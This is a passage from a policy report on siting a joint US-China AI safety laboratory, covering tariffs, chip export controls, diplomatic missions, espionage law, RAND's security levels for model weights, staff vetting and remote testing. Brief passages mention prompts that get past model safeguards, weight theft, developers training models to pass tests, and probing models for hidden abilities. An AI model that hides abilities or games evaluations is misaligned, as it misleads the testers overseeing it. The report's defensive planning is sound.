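Tariffs put pressure on the host's government instead of the laboratory. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on most Swiss goods, among the highest rates for any country, while President Trump complained about the American trade deficit with Switzerland. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, flew to Washington just before the tariff took effect but failed to reach an agreement. The tariff did not cover pharmaceuticals, Switzerland's largest export, but Swiss makers of watches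 and machines faced a rate more than twice that of their competitors in the EU.

In November 2025, after Swiss business leaders visited Trump, the United States and Switzerland agreed to reduce the US tariff on Swiss goods to 15 per cent. Switzerland offered lower tariffs on some American products, and Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United States. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind these US tariffs did not authorize them, but presidents can impose tariffs under other laws.

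The dispute had nothing to do with AI, and a laboratory in Geneva or Zurich would have kept working throughout. But the United States could use the same pressure to demand other concessions, such as fewer visas for Chinese engineers. The Swiss government would then have to choose between protecting the laboratory and protecting watchmakers' jobs. The host agreement would make it harder to give in, and Swiss officials might well refuse, but China could not be sure that they would.

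Austria has some protection because the EU negotiates trade terms for all its members, so the United States could not easily offer Vienna a separate deal. Singapore faced a US tariff of only 10 per cent in August 2025. That was still a disappointment, because Singapore has a free-trade agreement with the United States and buys more goods from the country than it sells to it.

The United States could sanction the laboratory or its staff directly. In 2025 it sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, mainly because of the court's case against Israeli leaders. The Netherlands, a NATO ally, could not prevent this. Banks and software companies with American business tend to avoid anyone under American sanctions, so sanctions on a Chinese director would make ordinary work difficult in all four cities. However, the United States never joined the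 court, and it would be more reluctant to damage a laboratory it helped pay for.

### What Beijing can withhold

China can claim control over technology that has left its territory, as it did when it ordered Manus and Meta to undo their $2 billion deal. Manus had moved to Singapore but still had operations in China. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who works on China and is quoted by Ang, expects Beijing to examine any AI start-up founded in China that tries to sell to an American buyer.

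The laboratory's Chinese scientists might bring testing software they had written in China. If relations worsened, Beijing could treat this software as Chinese technology and order them to withdraw it. The founding agreement would have to settle who owned such software before anyone used it.

Limits on travel would do more damage. Ang also quotes Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the data company Bright Data, who said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers could not leave the country without telling the government. Milli Chronicle mentions reported limits on staff movement at Chinese AI firms expanding abroad. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with a *Wall Street Journal* report from early 2025 that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

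China could limit its scientists' participation in the laboratory without banning it. Officials could approve postings slowly, call people home early or send only those they trusted, as the Soviet Union did in IIASA's first years. The laboratory would find it hard to prove that a delay was political. An assessment body could partly cope by meeting online, but an open research institute or a testing laboratory would lose staff it needed on site.

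China can also punish a host through trade. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, Beijing froze most political contact with Norway for six years, and Norwegian salmon exporters lost much of their Chinese market. Singapore received a milder warning in November 2016, when customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of its armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and held them for two months. China would have little reason to punish a host for a laboratory that it had joined. The greater danger is that the host would offer changes at the laboratory as a concession in a dispute over something else, such as sanctions.

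China can do the most harm by refusing to send researchers or share models, and it has other places to send its experts. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese government institute launched an initiative at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026. The initiative invites organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Beijing could send its testers to that initiative or to the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and still claim to support international cooperation.

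### An unequal balance

The United States can cut off things the laboratory needs every day, such as computing power, while China's main option is to withhold its participation. According to the UN scientific panel's first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarize, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The United States can also withdraw its money and people, as it did from IIASA.

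China dominates the processing of rare earths, which chip factories need. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, but suspended the controls under the Busan truce. A rare-earth embargo might not affect a laboratory with working computers for years. China also could not easily supply the laboratory with its own chips in place of American ones. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei could breach American export controls, so installing them might cause a dispute with the United States, one of the laboratory's members.

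This imbalance makes every neutral site less attractive to China, because an American official could stop much of the laboratory's work with one letter. Beijing could respond by leaving, which would hurt the laboratory more than a shortage of chips, since without China it would be another Western institute. But China has more to gain from staying in a testing laboratory than in an assessment body, so its threat to leave a testing laboratory would be less believable.

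The three host countries are not equally exposed:

| Form of pressure | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licence for ordinary orders of advanced chips, late 2026 | Not required | Not required | Required, unless the recipient is American-owned |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| General American tariff, August 2025 | 39% | 15%, as an EU member | 10% |
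| Example of Chinese pressure | Ambassador's warnings over sanctions | Mostly aimed at the EU as a whole | Seizure of vehicles in 2016 |

Singapore has the clearest disadvantage, because the restriction on chips is already in force and would affect the laboratory itself. Switzerland is more exposed than Austria to trade pressure because it negotiates alone, but Austria would be affected by any dispute the EU has with the United States or China, including disputes Austria did not start. These differences matter mostly to an institute that wants its own computers. For a laboratory that tests models, the greatest risk is losing access to them, and none of the three host countries is better placed than the others to prevent that.

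### Stockpiles, contracts and open models

The laboratory could buy several years' supply of chips before a crisis, since installed chips keep working when exports stop. But American controls still apply after delivery. A foreign data centre needs new authorization if it later starts giving Chinese companies more computing power than the rule allows, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

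Switzerland already has a stock of advanced chips in its Alps supercomputer, which contains more than 10,000 of Nvidia's superchips. By BIS's measure, letting Chinese companies use about 7 per cent of the machine would cross the threshold. Chinese scientists on the laboratory's own staff would probably not count as a company. An open research institute could do useful work on such a machine for years, but a testing laboratory that had to run the newest models itself would need new chips much sooner.

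Signed access agreements are weaker protection. Anthropic had agreements with its foreign partners in June 2026, but it obeyed the government's order on the day it was issued. A company can also withdraw access without a government order. The British AI Security Institute got no access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release that September, although American testers did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody has confirmed why. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so it had not lost access to American models in general.

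An agreement would protect the laboratory better if the American government signed it too. The government could give the laboratory a standing licence covering named staff of every nationality, and promise several months' notice before withdrawing it. A president could still cite national security to withdraw the licence sooner, but that would break a public promise.

The laboratory might also ask to keep a model's weights in its own building. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed the general control on weights that the diffusion rule had created. A company could perhaps now send weights to Zurich without a licence, unless it received a letter like the one in June. American officials would probably never let the weights leave, because the United States would struggle to get them back from premises that the host's police could not enter.

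Open-weight models give the best protection, because nobody can recall a model that the laboratory has already downloaded. Even the diffusion rule exempted them, and the order of June 2026 did not affect them. An open research institute could survive the loss of every American access agreement, but it would then depend more on Chinese companies, which release many of the best open models and could stop at Beijing's request. If they did, researchers could still use older models to study how models work, but a testing laboratory would have nothing new to test.

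## What diplomatic missions and international organizations add

A laboratory that depends on its members for chips, models and staff has to deal with their governments every week. In Geneva and Vienna, most governments already employ people for such work in permanent missions, which are diplomatic offices accredited to the international organizations in a city. An embassy, by contrast, deals with the host country's government. Singapore has embassies and Zurich has consulates, so a laboratory in either city would need another way for its members to oversee it.

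### How member states oversee an organization

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* (1975) gives the fullest description of how missions work. Too few states ratified it for it to enter into force, but missions in Geneva and Vienna work in much the same way.

A government begins by accrediting an ambassador. It sends the credentials, usually signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, to the organization rather than to the host country. An ordinary ambassador needs the host's approval, but under the convention a state chooses the head of its mission freely, so Switzerland could not easily turn away a Chinese representative just because the United States disliked him. One ambassador can also represent a country at several organizations, so China and the United States could add a laboratory in Geneva or Vienna to the duties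 of ambassadors they already have there.

A mission's staff do most of their work between formal meetings. They find out what the organization is doing, negotiate with its officials and with other missions, and report to their capital. The host country's police may not enter the mission, and the staff can send coded messages home. If the Chinese members objected to a research project, an American diplomat could hear about it over lunch and perhaps settle it before it reached the board.

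The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors meets in Vienna in March, June and December and twice in September, according to the IAEA's *Policy-making Bodies*. Governments use these meetings to put their positions on record. *The United States at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, November 2020* (2020) lists separate American statements on technical assistance, Iran, North Korea and safeguards agreements, under which countries accept inspections.

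The budget gives IAEA members a regular chance to change what the agency does. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), from the Vienna think tank VCDNP, explains that members negotiate a budget every two years and adjust it in the year between. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* describes how the Board recommends the budget to the General Conference of all members. Financial decisions there need a two-thirds majority, and each country has one vote, including the United States, which pays about a quarter of the regular budget.

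Large payers can regain some of that influence through voluntary contributions, which at the IAEA mainly support technical cooperation, nuclear security and safeguards, according to VCDNP. If the United States paid an AI laboratory extra for research on model theft and China paid extra for research on chips, the laboratory could gradually split into two national programmes. Its board would therefore need the right to refuse voluntary contributions.

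The convention covers only organizations with worldwide membership. A laboratory with ten or twenty members would therefore have to write the missions' rights into its own agreement with the host, even in Geneva.

### What the four cities already have

Fondation pour Genève's *Geneva, an International Role* (2026) counts 186 permanent missions and 42 international organizations in Geneva. *The Geneva ecosystem* (2026), from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), counts 184 and 43, and International Geneva's *Facts and figures* counts 183 and 40. By any of these counts, nearly every UN member has diplomats in the city. About 4,000 people work in the missions, according to FDFA's *International organizations*.

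Vienna's higher counts of missions and organizations don't measure the same things as Geneva's. The City of Vienna's *Vienna as a centre of international diplomacy* lists 199 multilateral representations, more than the UN has members, so some countries must have more than one. A government may have one mission for the UN bodies in Vienna and another for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body. The city also counts "quasi-international" organizations. It puts the total workforce of these bodies, including diplomats, at about 12,700, whereas the Swiss ministry gives 32,000 for Geneva.

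The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Find a Foreign Representative to Singapore* lists 78 resident embassies and high commissions and 18 international organizations. Few of these organizations have their headquarters in Singapore. The Asian Development Bank, for example, is based in Manila.

Zurich has the fewest diplomatic missions and international organizations of the four cities. The Swiss ministry mentions three international organizations outside Geneva, all in Bern and Basel. China has a consulate general in Zurich, which reports that its consul general has met the head of the cantonal government and that it received a delegation from Tsinghua University in February. Such contacts could help with visas and recruitment, but a consul doesn't normally negotiate an international body's budget.

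| | Geneva | Zurich | Vienna | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent missions | 183 to 186 | None | 199, with several for some states | None listed |
| Embassies | In Bern | In Bern | 124 | 78 |
| International organizations | 40 to 43 | None listed | Almost 50, broadly defined | 18, including branch offices |
| Best-known bodies | UN office, International Telecommunication Union, CERN | – | IAEA, CTBTO | APEC Secretariat |

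For a laboratory with two principal members, the total number of diplomatic missions in a city matters less than whether those two members are represented there. The United States and China both have missions in Geneva and Vienna, and embassies in Bern and Singapore. The total matters much more for an assessment body that wants nearly every government to take part, because more than a hundred UN members have no embassy in Singapore.

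### What a city without missions would do

A new site would be expensive for small countries. Even Switzerland has missions to the UN in only four cities, including Geneva and Vienna (FDFA, *Switzerland's UN Missions*, 2026). A poorer country would probably leave its seat in Singapore empty or send someone once a year.

The host would also need officials to look after the newcomers. In Geneva, the Swiss mission to the UN manages the legal status of organizations, foreign missions and their employees, including families and domestic staff, according to the FDFA's *Permanent Representation of Switzerland in Geneva* (2026). Singapore's foreign ministry already does some of this for the organizations the country hosts. Zurich could rely on the Swiss mission in Geneva and the federal government in Bern. The canton of Zurich has an *Office of External Affairs*, but the federal government would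 make the treaty.

If the laboratory worked in Zurich, the simplest solution would be to keep its seat in Geneva. Under the 1975 convention, missions belong where the organization has its seat, unless the organization's rules and the host state allow another place, so the diplomats would stay in Geneva. This would suit an open research institute, whose researchers might prefer some distance from the diplomats, better than a testing laboratory, where the diplomats would seldom see the people and computers they were supposed to watch.

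In Singapore, each member could give the job to someone at its embassy. The secretariat of APEC, whose members include the United States and China, is a small precedent. Member governments second officials to the secretariat, so each has its own people there.

Members can also oversee an international body without diplomatic missions. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel serves central banks, and its members include the American and Chinese central banks. Their governors or deputies fly in for meetings about every two months and, unlike most diplomats, are experts in the bank's subject. IIASA works similarly through its council of scientific organizations.

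An open research institute could copy either model and might well benefit, because few diplomats in Geneva could judge the quality of a programme on mechanistic interpretability. A testing laboratory would need faster contact with governments, since a finding about an unreleased model might be too urgent to hold for two months, but each government could post an AI specialist to Zurich or Singapore. Missions are therefore nearly essential for an assessment body with worldwide membership, but mostly a convenience for the other two kinds of laboratory.

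### What Vienna's experience of inspection is worth

Geneva hosts more missions and international organizations than Vienna, but Vienna hosts two that specialize in verification. The IAEA has spent decades checking what governments declare about their nuclear material, and the CTBTO monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The proposed AI inspectorate and Austria's proposed centre would face some of the same problems.

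Many of these problems are procedural, and people in Vienna know from experience which rules fail. The IAEA's members had to agree on who may inspect whom, how much notice an inspector gives, what happens to confidential information and who sees a report first. A country can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the most experienced ones. A testing laboratory would face the same difficulty if China rejected American testers one by one, or if the United States did the same to Chinese testers.

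The IAEA has less experience with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. As nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, so the agency has never had to examine their most sensitive facilities. Its inspections also rely on counting physical material. An inspector can weigh plutonium and seal the container, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place. Chips are a closer equivalent because inspectors can count them.

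The CTBTO may be the better model. The United States and China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it and it isn't in force. Both still help fund the organization and host monitoring stations. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, states build the stations and run them in cooperation with the CTBTO. Most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are already working. The data go to Vienna, where analysts process them and pass them to the members. Each government then decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

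An AI body could similarly collect incident reports in an agreed format from both countries and leave the conclusions to their governments. This would fit the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, and American officials who reject global regulation might tolerate it. But the CTBTO can detect an underground explosion that a government doesn't report, because the explosion sends waves through the rock, while a company that hides an AI incident may leave nothing for outsiders to detect.

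Vienna's advantage is that the missions there already employ people to negotiate about verification. Inspection experience is less tied to the city, because retired inspectors can move and a laboratory in Zurich could hire a few of them. The negotiators would be most useful to an inspectorate. They would also help an open research institute that worked on verification, but would do very little for one that worked on interpretability.

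### Governments in Geneva and researchers in Singapore

The AI meetings each city has hosted give some idea of whom it can attract. At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 UN members met with companies, researchers and civil society groups, as Tanner and colleagues report. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in over the previous six months. Governments' top priority was help for countries with little AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first, so a UN forum may be poorly suited to designing a safety laboratory.

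The United States took part in the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. At a later discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the dialogue was a good start and others found it abstract. Before the dialogue, Komaitis (2026) argued in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that nobody should expect consensus. He thought Geneva was useful as a place where rivals can start talking before they trust each other, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did there in 1985. A laboratory needs more trust than that before it can open.

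In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger (2026) calls international efforts on AI so far, including the UN's, "mostly disjointed and reactive", even though he runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and has every reason to speak well of the city's diplomacy. He prefers a light agreement on what counts as an extreme risk and on minimum safeguards. An assessment body could help write those definitions without access to closed models or much computing power.

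The dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue's present mandate ends with that session, although the UN's scientific panel has three years. If Austria is late with the concept for its proposed UN centre, the dialogue for which it is writing the concept may no longer exist.

Switzerland is to host the next global AI summit in Geneva a month later, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo reported in August that the government had set out the summit's broad outline. The summit belongs to the series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The series has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so the Geneva summit cannot found a laboratory by itself, but it could produce a statement of support. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025 and the United States refused, but both endorsed the one in New Delhi in February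 2026.

Singapore has had more success with researchers. On 26 April 2025, while a large machine-learning conference was in the city, its government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua helped plan the meeting. It led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May.

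The Consensus divides the field into three parts. Risk assessment covers how to measure what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result. Control covers how to monitor a system after release and intervene when it misbehaves. The Consensus also identifies research that competitors could share without giving much away, and compares this to the way rival aircraft makers share safety information. These research topics are close to the list of safer subjects, such as verification, that an open research institute could work on.

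However, the participants agreed on what was worth studying but not on who would study it. No government signed the document, and it created no institute, budget or timetable. In July 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute published joint tests of AI agents with other members of the network of safety institutes, which does not include China. The Consensus shows that American and Chinese researchers will come to Singapore and write a serious document together, but it is much weaker evidence that their governments would pay for a laboratory there.

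Singapore needed neither missions nor a UN office for this, and other cities could try the same method. Vienna hosted two of the largest machine-learning conferences in 2024, and safety researchers held a workshop beside one of them. In April 2024 Austria also hosted a conference on autonomous weapons, with delegates from more than 140 states. Geneva's UN meetings draw experts who can talk outside the formal sessions. At one in June 2026, an American who had spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI discussed its prospects on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026).

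### American withdrawals and UN job cuts

A city full of UN bodies may be a poor place for a laboratory that needs American money. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), which is based in Geneva, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, 31 of them within the UN. Several are in Geneva, including UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

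The list also included the IPCC, the usual model for an assessment body, whose secretariat is in Geneva. A new assessment body in Geneva would closely resemble an institution that the United States has just left. It would need little American money, but its reports would carry less weight with American companies if their government had withdrawn from it.

But the withdrawals depended more on an organization's subject than on its host city. Trump did not list the IAEA, the CTBTO or the International Telecommunication Union in Geneva, whose head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. He did list an anti-piracy organization with its centre in Singapore. A laboratory could probably keep American support in Geneva if Washington considered it useful, and choosing Singapore would not protect it if Washington considered it a waste of money.

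By early 2026 the United States owed the UN's regular budget more than $2 billion, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts for that year. The WHO, based in Geneva, expected to lose roughly 2,400 of its 9,400 posts worldwide between January 2025 and June 2026. The UN refugee agency, also based there, cut about 3,500 jobs in 2025, though most of its staff work elsewhere. UN employees demonstrated in Geneva against the cuts on 1 May 2025, according to a photograph caption in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

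Vienna appears to have suffered less, because its largest UN-related employer is the IAEA and governments still want nuclear inspections. But the UN drugs and crime office there depends heavily on voluntary contributions and lost American project funding in 2025.

In August 2026, Geneva still had about as many diplomatic missions as the UN has member states, so the job cuts have not yet damaged the part of the city's international presence that would be most useful to a laboratory. But if a long decline left the organizations there with less to decide, governments might keep fewer and more junior staff in Geneva.

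### Whether the cuts make hosting cheaper

Supporters of Geneva can reply that the cuts make this a good time to found a laboratory there. Offices are emptying, and many people who know how to run an international organization need work. The Swiss government also has strong reasons to help. International organizations, NGOs, missions and consulates provide one in ten jobs in the canton, according to International Geneva. In June 2025 the government proposed spending 269 million francs to support the city's international role.

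Austria has similar reasons. The economic institute WIFO estimated that international organizations, together with related missions, schools and events, added about €1.7 billion to the Austrian economy in 2023 and supported 16,100 full-time jobs. The foreign ministry commissioned the study, so the estimates may be high. Austria already charges the UN only seven cents a year in rent for its Vienna complex, so empty offices could do little to make the city cheaper.

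An assessment body could save a substantial amount, because rent, interpreters and a secretariat make up much of its budget. It could also hire experienced staff within weeks. The other two kinds of laboratory would save less, because they would spend most of their money on researchers and computing power. A testing laboratory might not be able to use an ordinary UN office if it had to keep a model's weights on the premises. Very few of the people who have lost their jobs in Geneva could test a frontier model. They are mainly administrators, lawyers, and health and aid workers, who could do work such as organizing the laboratory's board meetings.

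## Spying and the protection of secrets in neutral cities

The diplomatic missions that would help governments oversee a laboratory in Geneva or Vienna also give intelligence services a place to work. An intelligence officer with a diplomat's accreditation can meet people from any country, and a host country that catches him can usually only expel him. The Rechnungshof's *IKS-Elemente der Spionageprävention im Innenministerium, Verteidigungsministerium und Außenministerium* (2026), an audit of how three Austrian ministries guard against spies, lists the international organizations among the reasons for foreign interest in Austria, along with the country's location, EU membership, cooperation with NATO and research.

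Countries other than Russia and China also spy on international bodies. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the American government had intercepted telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. The Chinese government would have to assume that American services would listen to the laboratory's staff too, whichever city they worked in.

### What a spy could take

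An assessment body would have little worth stealing, because its evidence would already be public and its report soon would be. A foreign intelligence service might still want to know which government was asking the authors to soften a chapter. An open research institute could be nearly as relaxed about suspected spies as Raiffa was at Laxenburg.

A testing laboratory would have at least three kinds of secret. The most valuable are a model's weights, if the laboratory keeps a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief would avoid the training cost and could use the model without its owner's restrictions.

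Test results are also sensitive, because a rival could learn from them what an unreleased model can do. The laboratory would know of unpublished weaknesses too, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An attacker could use these until the company fixed them, and some might also work on other companies' models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

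| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary commercial data centre, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guards, visitor logs, regular training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Searches for hidden devices, approval of sensitive access by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A ban on devices near the weights, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
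| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company had to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people.

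The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), bases the building on American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It requires soundproofing, shielding against radio signals, and entry through a pair of interlocking doors. The secure area has no windows unless safety codes require them, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

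Such a building would be possible in any of the four cities, but arranging a response to alarms would be harder. The draft allows five minutes for a response if secret material is outside locked containers. An intergovernmental laboratory's immunities would keep the local police out, so it would need its own guards or a standing agreement that let the police in.

RAND's levels also fit a joint laboratory badly, because they depend on everyone in charge wanting to keep the same attackers out. The United States and China are probably the two states most capable of an attack that only SL5 could stop, and both would have staff inside. A laboratory in Zurich might be well protected against Russia or a criminal gang but still be vulnerable to its own member states.

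### Austria's gap for international organizations

Vindobona's *No More “Island of Spies”* describes Vienna as a long-standing and fairly risk-free "Eldorado" for foreign services. One reason is that section 256 of the criminal code, which carries six months to five years in prison, applies only to those who run or support a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria" (JUSLINE, *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*). A spy who copies files at the IAEA harms the agency and perhaps its members, but prosecutors also have to show harm to Austria.

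Other provisions do little to fill this gap. Section 254 covers state secrets and requires a danger of serious harm to Austria's defence or foreign relations (JUSLINE's *§ 254 StGB Ausspähung von Staatsgeheimnissen*). Section 319 bans military intelligence work for a foreign power on Austrian soil, whoever the victim is, but the maximum sentence is two years (JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*). A prosecutor might argue that a model's ability to find software flaws was a military matter, but that would be a new argument.

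The Rechnungshof reports that Austria's security agencies complained that prosecutors read section 256 too narrowly and dropped cases. In December 2024 the justice ministry responded with a broader reading, which the courts do not have to accept. The ministry advised that spying on an international organization in Vienna could harm Austria by damaging its reputation as a safe host, since organizations might then leave.

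On 11 November 2026 the Austrian cabinet agreed on a reform that would raise the maximum sentence for spying on Austria to ten years and punish spying on EU bodies or international organizations based in Austria with up to five, according to trend's *Spionagegesetz*. NEOS (2026), one of the three governing parties, says prosecutors would no longer have to show harm to Austria in such cases. Its coalition partner SPÖ (2026) adds that the reform would punish sabotage for foreign powers, including the manipulation of data. This would help a testing laboratory, because a falsified test result could do as much damage as a stolen one.

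The reform still has to go through the legislature, as Heute's *Kommt ganz sicher nicht* notes. Depending on the wording, a nongovernmental institute like IIASA might not count as an international organization, and a laboratory with its seat in Geneva and its computers in Vienna might fall outside the new offence. An earlier parliamentary motion, the Nationalrat's *3267/A XXVII. GP*, would have protected foreign states too, but the cabinet's plan does not seem to go that far.

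Austria's interior ministry also more than doubled its counter-espionage staff between 2017 and 2025, according to the Rechnungshof, although the intelligence directorate had still not received all the posts it wanted. The magazine trend reports that the present government has refused visas in 63 cases under a stricter policy for accrediting diplomats and expelled eight Russian diplomats.

Foreign services may still hesitate to share secrets with Austria. *Spionage-Reform*, an article on the partisan news site Unzensuriert, names the trial of Egisto Ott as one reason for the espionage reform. Ott worked for Austria's former domestic intelligence agency, and prosecutors accuse him of cooperating with Russian spies, which he denies. The agency had already lost the confidence of its foreign partners, and the government that took office in 2020 aimed to restore it. American officials would remember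 this if Vienna offered to guard an AI model.

### Switzerland and Singapore

Swiss law protects somewhat more people than section 256 does. Article 272 of the criminal code bans political spying for a foreign state to the detriment of Switzerland or its citizens, residents or organizations. A Chinese researcher living in Geneva would be a resident, so Swiss law would protect her against spies from either power. It is less clear whether an international organization counts as a Swiss organization under the article.

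Article 273 may be more useful to a testing laboratory because it covers business secrets. It bans obtaining them for foreign governments or companies, or passing them on to them, but only if the secrets have a sufficient connection with Switzerland. Weights in a Zurich data centre might qualify. The laboratory could break the same law itself if it sent Washington or Beijing a report containing a company's secrets without the company's consent.

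The Swiss government can also refuse to authorize a prosecution for political spying if it thinks the national interest requires it. Both powers would know that a theft from the laboratory might never come to court because the government wanted to avoid a quarrel.

Foreign intelligence services are active in Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service wrote in its 2023 report that about 220 people were accredited at the Russian missions in Geneva and Bern, and that at least a third of them probably worked for Russian intelligence. It also said that Chinese officers often pose as scientists, journalists or business people. Zurich's lack of missions may therefore help more against Russian spies than against Chinese ones, who could find a university city convenient.

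The closest case to an attack on a testing laboratory involved the Swiss federal laboratory in Spiez, which analyses samples for the international chemical weapons inspectorate. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the inspectorate's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their car contained equipment for breaking into the inspectorate's wireless network. The Dutch said the men had planned to travel on to Spiez. Russia denied that they were spying. Swiss neutrality did not deter them, but radio shielding and a ban on wireless devices might have made their equipment useless.

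Singapore has stronger security powers and fewer diplomatic missions. Its Official Secrets Act allows up to 14 years in prison for spying, but only for a purpose prejudicial to Singapore's safety or interests, which leaves much the same gap as Austrian law. The rest of the act mainly protects government information and restricted places, though the government could perhaps declare the laboratory one. The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 mostly targets covert political influence, such as online campaigns, and would do little against the theft of a model.

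Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student and the country's best-known recent spy, worked mainly against the United States. He pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from Americans with military or government jobs. He paid some applicants to write reports, which he sent to China. After he served his sentence, Singapore detained him under its Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial. His detention might reassure American officials, but the Chinese government could worry that its scientists in Singapore would have little protection if the United States accused them of spying.

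### Who would vet the staff

The SL5 draft puts employees in five tiers by how closely the employer has checked them. Only the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private employer can check people well enough to stop the most capable states, and suggest that governments may have to help. A joint laboratory would then have to decide which government to ask.

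The United States would not trust a Chinese security check, and China would not let American investigators question its scientists about their families and political contacts. Swiss, Austrian or Singaporean officials could do the checks instead, but they have few ways to confirm what a candidate did in Hefei ten years ago. They could get records from American or European police more easily. A strict rule applied equally to all nationalities would therefore probably exclude more Chinese candidates than American ones.

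In 2024, ETH Zurich published criteria for screening applicants from China and several other countries, partly to comply with export controls. Chinese students objected that the criteria discriminated against them. The university was trying to prevent the misuse of fairly ordinary research, so a laboratory with unreleased models would have to be much stricter.

Lax vetting would satisfy Beijing, but the laboratory could lose its access to closed American models. Austria might have particular trouble with vetting. The Rechnungshof found that checks on government contractors' staff relied on what the staff said about themselves, and that officials had no legal basis for using intelligence about the companies.

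As a compromise, each government could vet its own nationals, and the laboratory could limit what any of them could do alone. For example, opening the weights could require an American and a Chinese employee acting together. The SL5 draft already requires two people for such operations, to reduce the harm a single disloyal employee can do. The rule should work better if the two are loyal to rival governments.

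Pairing would protect the files better than the ideas in them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that people can pass on some of the know-how behind an AI system in a brief conversation, or pick it up from a glance at a screen. The laboratory could restrict American staff to American models and Chinese staff to Chinese ones, but it would then operate as two separate national laboratories.

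### Leaving the models with their developers

The laboratory could query the models remotely, so that the weights never come to the host city. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to its full weights, and remote access would suit many ordinary tests, such as checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

Remote testing would leave a thief in Geneva or Singapore much less to steal, but it would let the developer see the test questions. A Chinese tester would have to reveal methods to an American company with every query, and the company might train its model to pass the test. Query limits could also hinder thorough tests, which can need a great many answers. RAND recommends such limits from SL3 upwards to make models harder to imitate.

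Thiergart and colleagues list fine-tuning, along with mechanistic interpretability, as research that needs the weights themselves. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. A tester might use it to find out whether a model has hidden abilities, or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A developer could do some of this at the laboratory's request, but the laboratory would then have to trust the company it was supposed to be checking.

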